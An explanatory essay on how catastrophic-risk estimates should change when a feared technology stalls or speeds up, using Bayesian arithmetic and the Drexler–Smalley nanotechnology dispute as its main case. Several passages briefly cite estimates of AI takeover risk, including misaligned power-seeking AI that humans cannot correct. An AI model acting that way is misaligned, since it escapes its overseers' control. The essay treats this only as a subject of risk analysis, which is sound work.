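# How estimates of catastrophic risk should change when a feared technology stalls or speeds up

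## What a catastrophic risk estimate contains and how evidence changes it

A catastrophic risk estimate is the probability that a technology will cause harm on a very large scale by a stated date. An example is a 6% chance that some new kind of machine kills a large part of humanity before 2050. Physicists worried about such risks before the first nuclear weapon, biologists argued over gene splicing in the 1970s, and engineers later argued over self-copying molecular machines. Today much of the argument concerns artificial intelligence. Technologies seldom develop on the schedule that worried people expected. Some stall for decades and others come early, and anyone who has estimated the risk must then decide how the change of pace affects their estimate.

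Slow progress in a feared technology often lowers the risk of catastrophe, and fast progress often raises it. Finding the exceptions requires breaking the risk estimate into its components.

### Arrival and danger

A catastrophic risk estimate combines two probabilities. The *arrival probability* is the chance that a technology with the feared capability exists by the stated date. The *danger given arrival* is the chance of a catastrophe by that date if the technology arrives, allowing for whatever defences people have built by then. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly divides this century's risk from superintelligent AI into the probability that people create it and the probability that an existential catastrophe follows.

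Multiplying the two gives the risk. But a technology that arrives in 2030 has twenty years in which to do damage before 2050, and one that arrives in 2049 has a single year, so the exact version is a sum over possible years of arrival:

risk by date T = sum, over every year t up to T, of P(arrival in year t) × P(catastrophe by T, given arrival in year t)

The terms can simply be added because the technology arrives for the first time in only one year.

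The probabilities of arrival and danger can be multiplied even if they depend on each other, because the danger is already conditional on arrival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, about a similar split, that the multiplication rule doesn't require independence. The paper also warns, more importantly in practice, that routes to disaster that bypass the specified event need their own term unless the forecaster openly sets their probability to zero. For instance, a weaker version of a technology might do terrible harm without meeting the definition of "arrival".

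Forecasters often break the danger down further. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies six probabilities, 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, to reach about 5% by 2070. The first 65% is the arrival probability for advanced AI systems that can plan and act. The other five multiply to about 8%, the danger given arrival. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the danger down differently. For a catastrophe to occur, AI must take over and must then be either misaligned, or aligned but closed to correction by humans.

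This arithmetic does not improve the inputs. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asks whether any published estimate has a justification that a government could offer to the people burdened by its policies. That is a fair challenge, and the formula does not answer it. The formula does let us check whether someone's revisions make sense given their starting numbers.

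### One technology, four estimates

In a hypothetical example, an analyst at the start of 2027 gives a technology a 60% chance of arriving by 2050, spread evenly over three eight-year periods. The analyst thinks arrival itself carries a 4% chance of catastrophe and each further year with the technology in the world adds half a percentage point. The second column shows the resulting danger for each period, counting from the middle of the period to 2050. The other columns show the chance of arrival in each period and what it contributes to the risk.

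| Arrival in | Danger by 2050 | At the start | After a stall | After an acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2034 | 14% | 20% → 2.8% | 0% → 0% | 40% → 5.6% |
| 2035–2042 | 10% | 20% → 2.0% | 20% → 2.0% | 20% → 2.0% |
| 2043–2050 | 6% | 20% → 1.2% | 20% → 1.2% | 20% → 1.2% |
| By 2050 | | 60% × 10% = 6% | 40% × 8% = 3.2% | 80% × 11% = 8.8% |

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in calling the danger of each advance *step hazard* and the danger of each month spent living with the technology *state hazard*. A state hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of catastrophe within the year 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

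A stall rules out the early arrivals. The arrival probability drops to 40%, and the average danger drops from 10% to 8% because the remaining arrivals are late ones, with few years left before 2050. Both drops come from timing alone. A stall may also give people time to build defences. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that a later launch is less likely to be disastrous because safety work advances in the meantime. McAleese guesses that each year of research takes about one percentage point off the risk from superintelligent AI, starting from 50% in 2022, and calls both numbers very uncertain. But waiting adds risk if a dangerous early version already exists. Gan points out that spreading the same advances over more months leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard.

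An acceleration raises the probability of arrival to 80%. If the danger after arrival stays at 11%, the risk is 80% × 11% = 8.8%. But the analyst may think that defenders will now be caught unready and raise the danger to 15%, which makes the risk 80% × 15% = 12%. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives two reasons to expect this with AI: capabilities may outrun safety work, and a sudden jump may skip the small, survivable accidents from which societies usually learn.

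Now suppose that the same burst of progress also shows that the technology is easy to control. The chance of arrival is still 80%, but the danger falls to 4%, so the risk is 80% × 4% = 3.2%. Such discoveries do happen as a technology develops. Ord mentions AI systems that reason in ordinary language, which researchers can read, and thinks earlier thinkers would have found that miraculous.

So faster progress can double the risk or nearly halve it. Because the probability of arrival rose by a third, the risk falls only if the danger falls by more than a quarter, to below 7.5%.

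The example also shows how much a single figure leaves out. An analyst who has watched a stall and one who has watched a well-behaved acceleration both report 3.2%. If progress resumes after the stall, the first analyst should raise the estimate, perhaps by a lot. The second already expects the technology to arrive and has much less reason to revise.

### By 2050, or ever

Suppose the analyst also gives the technology a 90% chance of arriving *eventually*, and thinks the danger stops growing once it reaches 20%. The risk of a catastrophe ever happening is then 90% × 20% = 18%.

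The stall moved twenty percentage points of the probability of arrival from before 2035 to after 2050. This nearly halved the risk of catastrophe by 2050, from 6% to 3.2%, but left the risk of it ever happening at 18%. If people use the extra years to reduce the final danger from 20% to 18%, the long-run risk falls to 16.2%, a much smaller proportional reduction than in the risk by 2050. A stall greatly changes the long-run risk only if it shows that the technology may be impossible, or if people use the extra time to build very good defences. The Drexler–Smalley dispute over molecular nanotechnology was about whether the feared machines were possible at all.

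Readers compare published estimates even though they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. Carlsmith warns that the report's 5% is specifically for 2070, and that it would be higher for a later date or if the arrival of advanced AI were taken as given. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave an average 18% chance that human-level machine intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe, and compares it with Ord's 10% for AI in the twenty-first century. Only the 18% assumes that such intelligence arrives, so the comparison works only if arrival this century is very likely, as McAleese explicitly assumes. Gan uses a 75% figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which covers about eighteen months of development at full speed, starting when AI has fully automated software engineering. One person could hold all four estimates without contradiction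 if they thought development at full speed very unlikely.

### How much a piece of news should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 60% chance is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets it out, is:

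new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The developers of the invented technology have promised a working prototype by the end of 2028. The analyst estimates that they have a one-in-three chance of missing this date if the technology will arrive by 2050, and a three-in-four chance if it won't. They miss it. The likelihood ratio is 1/3 ÷ 3/4 = 4/9, so the odds of arrival fall from 1.5 to 2/3, and the probability falls from 60% to 40%. This is the stall in the table. If the prototype had worked on time, the ratio would have been 2/3 ÷ 1/4 = 8/3, the odds would have risen to 4, and the probability would have risen to 80%.

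How much a missed date should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the miss is if the technology will never arrive than if it will, not on how disappointing it is. If developers in this field miss their dates 70% of the time with technologies that do arrive and 75% of the time with those that don't, a miss should lower an analyst's probability of arrival only from 60% to about 58%. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong. Technology news is mostly weak signals with an occasional strong one, so people who follow it will probably overreact to most of it and underreact to the few reports that should change their estimates most.

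Arrival and danger also need separate likelihood ratios. A prototype that works on time is good evidence about arrival, but it may be no evidence about whether anyone can control the finished technology.

### Today's number is an average of tomorrow's

Before the prototype is due, the analyst can work out how likely each result is. A miss has probability 60% × 1/3 + 40% × 3/4 = 50%. The estimate is therefore equally likely to move to 40% or to 80%, and the average of the two is 60%, the analyst's current estimate.

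For someone who reasons consistently, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, each weighted by how likely they are to hold it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave this rule its name. The rule also applies to the overall risk. If a stall and an acceleration are equally likely, and the risk would be 3.2% after a stall and 8.8% after an acceleration, then today's estimate must be 6%. If the analyst also expects to learn, after an acceleration, whether the risk is 12% or 3.2%, then the 8.8% average implies about a 64% chance of bad news on control, which would put the risk at 12%.

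The rule limits how likely a large increase in one's estimate can be. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, note that a consistent reasoner who starts at 5% can reach 100% at most 5% of the time, and they use the rule to build a statistical test for people who revise too much. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, concludes more generally that there should never be more than a 50% chance that one's probability will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

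Carlsmith had run into that limit personally. Soon after publishing the 5% estimate, Carlsmith more than doubled it, having noticed that it implied only about an 8% risk once the machines existed, and that seeing them would be more frightening than that. The essay illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of doom at 50% on seeing such a system and at 10% otherwise. To be consistent, their estimate today should be 80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%. But the system seems unreal from a distance, so the person guesses 20% instead of 50% and reports 18%. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, the estimate jumps to 50%, even though the person had expected such a system.

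An estimate that will probably rise is not always mistaken, however. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the people aboard. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign in a mile. There is an 80% chance that they see no sign and the risk rises to 10%, and a 20% chance that they see the sign and the risk drops to zero, so the average is still 8%.

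By contrast, the researcher Ben Garfinkel stresses that someone who puts a risk at 10% should think there is about a 90% chance that much greater clarity would leave them less worried. Both can be true, because people often learn whether a technology is coming before they learn how dangerous it is. Worry rises as arrival becomes more certain, then usually falls as the danger becomes clearer. If evidence about the danger never comes, the worry stays. Garfinkel suspects that this partly explains why people concerned with existential risk worry most about the hazards that are hardest to analyse.

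All of this applies only if the person's earlier estimate was carefully considered. If it was simply wrong, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the right number at once, even if that looks inconsistent.

### Over-hyped, under-hyped and the trouble with famous cases

Here, a technology is *over-hyped* if it arrived later than informed people expected or has not arrived at all, and *under-hyped* if it arrived sooner. Both terms describe only timing, so a technology of either kind can be harmless or deadly. "Informed people" means those who knew the technical work, since journalists, investors and scientists may have very different expectations in the same year.

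Molecular nanotechnology is a well-known example of a feared technology that stalled, and nuclear fission, which eminent physicists dismissed as a source of power or weapons, is a well-known example of one that sped up. These cases are well known because somebody turned out to be badly wrong. If ninety out of a hundred feared technologies developed at about the expected pace and ten did not, historians would write about the ten. A reader who counted the famous cases would then conclude that experts are nearly always wrong about timing, even though they were right nine times in ten.

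Counting catastrophes also fails because nobody would be left to record the history of a technology that had killed everyone. We can still learn a good deal about mechanisms from famous cases, such as how a stall changed people's minds, which evidence they ignored, and why a frightening technique turned out to be manageable. But we cannot use these cases to estimate the base rate, the share of feared technologies that stall, arrive early or do great harm. That would require a list of feared technologies made before anyone knew how they turned out.

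## The Drexler–Smalley dispute over molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to manufacture things with machines that join molecules one at a time in chosen positions. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and warned early on that people could do enormous damage with it. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, answered that such machines could never exist. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. If he was right, the technology had zero probability of arriving, and the danger it would pose if it arrived did not matter. Anyone estimating the risk had to decide how much weight to give his judgment.

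### What Drexler proposed

Drexler's first paper on the subject, *Molecular Engineering* (1981), proposed a route that started from biology. Chemists would learn to design proteins, the large molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions, and would use them to build machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms precisely. Cells already contain a similar molecular machine, the ribosome, which links small molecules called amino acids in the order a genetic message specifies.

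The popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the *molecular assembler*, a proposed machine that builds products by positioning molecules mechanically. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares it to an industrial robot that holds a reactive molecule in place to control where and when it reacts. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler.

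By the time Drexler published *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, his design had moved a long way from biology. The book described a desktop factory with computers, conveyors and positioning arms, in which small devices would make molecular parts and larger devices would join them. A mechanical device would bring two reactive molecules together at a chosen spot and keep them away from everything else, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules in a liquid collide at random until some react. The factory would produce a huge amount for its weight, because a moving part a million times smaller can cycle a million times faster.

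"Molecular nanotechnology" could mean a wet machine made of protein, a free-roaming robot that copies itself, or a dry factory on a desk. Much of the later confusion arose because people took objections to one of these as objections to all of them.

### What people feared

In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) recalls that *Engines of Creation* had a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", in which Drexler named replicating assemblers as a threat to life on Earth. In the best-known version of this fear, "grey goo", a machine escapes and copies itself out of whatever material it finds until it has consumed the living world.

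The other worry was that a government or a small group with a desktop factory could make new weapons quickly and cheaply, and make more factories too. This danger did not depend on a runaway machine. Drexler thought the danger was a reason to develop the technology faster, and told Smalley that failing to develop it in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a much larger audience in April 2000. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. According to The Register (2000), Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication, which he thought more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction because producing it would not require massive facilities.

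### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley replied in *Scientific American* in September 2001 with *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, which begins with arithmetic showing why people feared self-replicating nanobots. A single nanobot placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of anything. But if it consists of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in one second. After doubling every second for a minute, there would be 2^60 nanobots, about a billion billion, and together they could make 50 kilograms of product a second. Smalley conceded that there might be no way to stop such machines, then gave two reasons why nobody could build them.

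In an ordinary reaction, Smalley wrote, five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site move together in a region about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. Each atom affects the others, so a machine must hold every one with a separate manipulator to control the result. The "fat fingers" problem is that these manipulators are themselves made of atoms and won't all fit in the region.

The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom will bond to the manipulator carrying it, so it will often be impossible to release the atom in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world."

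The fat-fingers argument comes close to proving that a machine with one finger per atom could not work, but it fails against a machine that holds a whole molecule by one end, because the atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place. The sticky-fingers argument has a logical gap, because Smalley wrote that release would "often" be impossible, and a designer needs only the cases where it is possible.

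### The rebuttal of 2001

Drexler and seven colleagues, including Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, published a rebuttal later that year. They wrote that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single "finger" brings the other. They could point to a 1999 experiment at Cornell University by Wilson Ho and a colleague, Lee, who used a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose sharp tip can image and move single atoms. Ho and Lee picked up a carbon monoxide molecule from a silver surface, carried it to an iron atom and released it, and the two bonded. Freitas and Merkle add that chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods, so that the machine would only have to join them, which would ease the crowding.

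The Cornell experiment disproved the universal claim, but it gives much less support to the idea of a molecular factory. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with such microscopes, made this point at a public debate in Nottingham that Scott, Jones and Moriarty record in *Nanotechnology* (2005). The experiment took place at 13 kelvin, close to absolute zero. Nobody had yet used a microscope tip to pull a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface, which Moriarty called the most basic step in building with diamond as Drexler proposed.

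The rebuttal also objected that Smalley had assumed a billion atomic placements a second, whereas *Nanosystems* had suggested about a million, and that at his rate the machines would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. This is a fair criticism of Smalley's reading of the proposal, but neither of the finger problems depends on speed. The slower rate also does little to ease worries about grey goo. At a million atoms a second, a billion-atom machine copies itself in about 17 minutes, and sixty doublings take about 17 hours instead of one minute.

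The rebuttal's best argument was that ribosomes make proteins in every living cell, which they could not do if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental obstacles to building molecules by position.

### The letters of 2003

Smalley did not respond for two years. In an open letter in April 2003, Drexler accused him of attacking a straw man, arguing that no proposal included "Smalley fingers" and that they solved no problem. He called for an independent scientific review and quoted Smalley's own maxim that scientists who say something is possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who say it is impossible are probably wrong. In July, Drexler wrote again to ask whether Smalley's silence meant that he had abandoned his 2001 position.

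Smalley replied in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, which printed four letters together on 1 December 2003. He agreed that a tool like an enzyme (a protein that speeds up particular reactions) or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work in water, so a machine that depended on them could not make anything that is unstable in water. It could never produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium, and it would share the weaknesses of living things. A machine that worked without water, he wrote, would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries," and he asked Drexler to describe it.

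Drexler answered that the factories in *Nanosystems* contained no enzymes, cells or swarms of nanobots. He argued that mechanical positioning would replace the solvents and random motion used in a flask, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. With suitable reactants, a device could carry out a million steps a second as reliably as a computer performs switching operations. He added that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, for example by reacting gases on a surface.

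Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. Drexler had advised choosing different conditions or a different product whenever a reaction went wrong, but Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that work reliably could be anything but "a very, very short list."

Smalley's point about water was wrong as a claim about all enzymes. In a further reply, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, Drexler noted that many enzymes work in other liquids, as the chemist Alexander Klibanov had been reporting since 1984. The semiconductor industry also relies on chemistry without water. These examples show that chemistry can work without water, but not that a robot arm can steer it site by site.

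The short list is, I think it fair to say, the objection Smalley should have opened with in 2001.

The dry factory, the design Drexler was actually defending, would need many different reactions to make its conveyors, bearings and computers, and each reaction would have to go right nearly every time. If one placement in a million fails, a machine of a billion atoms contains a thousand defects. Drexler proposed building in redundancy and picking better reactions. Engineers normally work this way, but the approach assumes that there are enough good reactions to pick from. Moriarty, in Nottingham, thought that very few of the many materials possible in principle might be usable in practice.

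### What the ribosome proves

The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can follow instructions and build precise products despite heat and quantum uncertainty. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, accepted this at the Nottingham debate. He called biology a tremendous existence proof for a radical nanotechnology but denied that it proved Drexler's version possible.

Jones's reason was that the machines in cells, unlike ordinary machines, are floppy, and water molecules constantly knock them about. At that scale, friction and random knocks matter far more than inertia, and cells exploit the knocks. A muscle protein, for example, changes shape because water molecules collide with it. Drexler's factory would use stiff materials to resist this random motion, so the ribosome's success is weak evidence that the factory would work. Jones also worried about contamination.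 Simulations of molecular bearings generally assumed perfect surfaces, but a single stray molecule between two moving parts could set off uncontrolled reactions.

John Storrs Hall, who co-wrote the 2001 rebuttal, replied that although cats and dogs have no wheels, bacteria have propellers and one common enzyme has a motor and a shaft. Evolution seems to favour rotating machinery at the scale at which Drexler wanted to use it. This is a reasonable point about shapes, but the enzyme is made of protein and sits in a wet cell.

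The closer a design stays to the ribosome, the better the evidence that it can work, but the less it resembles the machine people feared. Jones thought a real nanobot would look something like a bacterium. Smalley's remark about the weaknesses of water-based life is therefore relevant to how dangerous the technology would be if it arrived, as well as to how likely it is to arrive. A water-based assembler might be dangerous in the way a germ is, but it could not make steel weapons.

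### Why no experiment settled it

Neither man proposed an experiment that would have changed his own mind. Smalley's difficulty was partly logical, because a failed attempt at one reaction would not have shown that he was right. Freitas and Merkle point out that a single working design proves feasibility, while a proof of impossibility must cover every design, including those nobody has imagined.

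Drexler could have settled the matter by building a working molecular factory, but the tools to build one did not exist. A smaller experiment that failed would have ruled out only one reaction, and he could have turned to another. Neither Drexler's request for a review nor Smalley's request for an explanation could produce new data.

When Hall said in Nottingham that nobody had found a "showstopper", meaning a proof that molecular nanotechnology could not be done, Peter Feibelman replied from the audience that there were no "showstarters" either. A partial test was possible, because simulations had predicted that a tip could pull a hydrogen atom off diamond. The two sides could have agreed in advance on a required success rate over, say, a thousand attempts. A good result would have covered only one reaction on one material, a small part of what a factory would need, but it would have been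 more evidence than either side had.

### The 2006 review

Drexler did get a review of sorts. A law passed two days after the December 2003 exchange called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules fall into place by themselves, as they do in a growing crystal, which was not what the two men had argued about. For the resulting National Research Council report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee chose to consider machines that build with molecular precision as well.

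The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, but declined to give a verdict on Drexler's proposals. The calculations used accepted science, but many of the key ideas remained undemonstrated. The committee judged that no one could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could perform, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which later became a reality, and to studies of space elevators, which remain a doubtful prospect. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

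The committee's 2006 report is evidence against Smalley's claim of a fundamental barrier, since a committee that had seen a sound proof of impossibility would presumably have mentioned it. The report provides hardly any evidence about whether or when the factories will arrive, because a careful committee would probably have written much the same report whether they were forty years away or would never exist.

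Moriarty's position eight years later was similar, though he was more pessimistic about timing. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he said that atomically precise manufacturing, the later name for factory-scale production by such machines, was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow set of materials. He thought that, optimistically, building small three-dimensional objects atom by atom might take another thirty years, and that the debate had not changed much in the past ten years.

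### How much "never" should have counted

A reader at the start of 2004 might have given Drexler's factories a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 before learning that a Nobel laureate had called them impossible. How much that estimate should change depends on whether the laureate offered a proof, an unsolved problem or an expert's doubt. The figures below are rough guesses at how likely each of these would be if the factories were going to arrive by 2050 and if they were not.

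| Evidence | If they will arrive | If they won't | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that covers every design and survives expert checking | 0.2% | 20% | 1/100 | 0.4% |
| No demonstration of the first step on diamond by 2004 | 60% | 90% | 2/3 | 22% |
| An eminent chemist's doubt, after reading the reasons | 45% | 60% | 3/4 | 24% |

A real impossibility proof is devastating, but Smalley did not offer one. Freitas and Merkle give the example of the halting problem in computer science. Mathematicians have proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, and the proof covers even programs that nobody has written. Smalley's argument covered only machines with a finger for every atom. Drexler had never proposed such a machine, so ruling it out should have left the 30% estimate unchanged.

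An unsolved engineering problem is much weaker evidence, because every technology that is decades away has many. The lack of a successful experiment deserves some weight, because twenty years had passed since Drexler's first paper. But few people had tried, so it was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The doubt of an eminent chemist is harder to weigh. Someone who had heard only the headline might reasonably have used a ratio of 1/2, assuming that Smalley had a good argument. A reader who finds that the article's argument does not address Drexler's proposal should move the ratio partway back toward 1. The ratio should stay somewhat below 1, because a chemist of Smalley's experience may have a sound sense of how reactions go wrong even when his stated reasons are poor.

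Other scientists agreed with Smalley. Foresight Institute's *rhetoric heats up among nanotech researchers* quotes the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who said that nobody could build a self-replicating robot at any size, let alone a nanometre-scale one. The engineer Evelyn Hu, also quoted there, thought Drexler's vision still lay ahead. The opinions of several chemists with the same training and the same reasons are not independent evidence, so multiplying by 3/4 for each chemist would count the same evidence more than once.

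Freitas and Merkle argue that readers should heavily discount experts' claims that a technology is impossible. They cite Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off. They could also have cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy in 1933. But famous mistakes like these cannot show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible.

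Both men also had something to gain. Smalley was a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, and MIT Technology Review described him as the director of a new $33 million nanotechnology centre at Rice. He worried openly that frightening stories would weaken public support for the field, and in his last letter he told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children." Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare society for technologies like molecular nanotechnology. His reputation rested on the designs that Smalley called a daydream, and he wanted public money for a coordinated engineering programme.

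These interests make each man's confidence weaker evidence, though either could still be right. If Smalley would have dismissed the nanobots in public whether or not they were feasible, the two probabilities in the last row of the table are closer together and their ratio is closer to 1. The same caution applies to Drexler's statement that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny. Moriarty said in 2014 that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive critique, so the analysis may have survived partly because hardly anyone had examined it.

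Multiplying the ratios for the missing experiment and the expert's doubt gives 1/2, which would lower the reader's estimate from 30% to about 18%. But chemists doubted the machines partly for lack of experiments, so this calculation counts the same fact twice and lowers the estimate slightly too much. About 20% seems right.

The chance of an early arrival should have fallen further. Drexler's own plan had several stages, and hardly anyone had begun the first. Freitas and Merkle suggested that an assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They noted that 45 years had separated the first hand-operated self-copying device, a set of blocks in 1957, from the first automatic one, made of Lego in 2002. They then added 45 years to the dates of experiments in the 1970s in which biologists had put together a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas. One interval between two toy-sized machines is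 weak evidence for a date, and the predicted years passed without an assembler.

Assuming molecular nanotechnology would be just as dangerous if it arrived, lowering the probability of its arrival from 30% to 20% would have cut the reader's estimate of the risk by a third. A reader who mistook Smalley's "never" for a proof would have cut the estimate about seventyfold.

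## How estimates of nanotechnology risk fell after 2003

In the early 2000s, molecular nanotechnology topped a leading list of threats to human survival. By 2022, the equivalent of about one full-time researcher was working on strategy for managing the technology, according to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (Hilton, 2022). Hilton wrote the article for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good.

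It is harder to say how far the risk estimates themselves fell, because the published figures cover different periods, and some give the probability that the technology arrives while others give the probability that it kills people.

### The ranking of 2002

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The paper listed ways a sudden disaster could cause extinction, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, a genetically engineered germ fifth, and accidental grey goo sixth. Bostrom offered this ranking tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

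Bostrom's reasons mostly concerned how dangerous nanotechnology would be if it were developed. Someone with the mature technology could release self-copying robots on purpose. Building such a robot looked much easier than building a worldwide defence against it. The work would also require no rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors could spot. Two rival states with the technology might also have strong reasons to arm as fast as possible and to strike first.

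Bostrom worried less about accidents because engineers could prevent them by avoiding self-replication, keeping the robots in sealed containers, or making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature.

### The 2004 revision of grey goo

In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, the research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which argued that molecular manufacturing does not need small self-replicating robots. According to the Institute of Physics press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), simple robot arms fixed in place inside a larger factory would be more practical than a swarm. An arm removed from the factory would do nothing, and the factory would sit on a desk like a printer and need purified raw materials.

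The factories could still multiply, which is why the paper's title includes the word "exponential". In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix gives the example of a factory that copies itself in a day and so becomes a billion factories in a month. But people would have to supply each factory with materials, which makes a runaway accident very unlikely. That requirement would not prevent an arms race, and Phoenix and Drexler named the mass production of non-replicating weapons as the more serious danger.

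A week after the press release, Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" and said that researchers had begun to abandon small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. *Nanosystems* had described a factory instead in 1992. The 2004 paper therefore contained little new for close readers of that book, but it gave people who knew only *Engines of Creation* good reason to worry less about accidents.

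The paper is less relevant to the scenario at the top of Bostrom's list, in which somebody builds the replicators on purpose. Drexler thought nobody had an incentive to do such difficult engineering, but Phoenix told GiveWell ten years later that somebody would probably try eventually. The builder would have to fit a factory, a computer, and equipment for gathering and processing raw material into a mobile machine too small to clean up. If industry never makes free-roaming replicators, an attacker must design one from scratch instead of stealing or modifying an existing one. This lowers the danger somewhat, by an amount that depends on how capable the attackers are.

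### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, including these:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
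| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The worst single nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants ranked nanotechnology weapons and AI as the joint most likely specific causes of extinction, but thought the weapons were much more likely than AI to kill a million people. They also thought the weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. If the 2004 argument had persuaded them that accidents were impossible, their combined estimate of extinction risk from nanotechnology would have fallen only from about 5.5% to 5%.

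Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on catastrophe may be more worried than most. The survey also did not separate the chance that the technology would arrive from the danger it would pose if it did, so the 5% could reflect a likely technology that poses little danger or an unlikely one that poses great danger.

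### Estimates of arrival, 2014 to 2022

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy investigated the subject in 2014 and 2015, mainly by interviewing five people who knew the field. Its report, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), gives no probability that the technology will arrive or cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was feasible, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. It judged that the technology received little attention but did "not yet pose a significant risk."

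Drexler and Phoenix had the shortest timelines of the five. They thought a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade if people invested heavily and agreed on how to build it. According to GiveWell's notes, Moriarty, one of the other three, thought advanced manufacturing of this kind was extremely unlikely before the mid-2040s.

Jones also questioned how dangerous nanotechnology would be. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he argued that the price of a factory's products would have to cover the cost of designing them, as the price of a transistor does, so a factory might not make huge numbers of weapons cheaply. He also expected other frightening weapons, such as cheap armed robots, to become a threat much sooner. His argument about cost is a reason to lower estimates of the danger if nanotechnology arrives, while his point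 about robots only makes nanotechnology less urgent by comparison.

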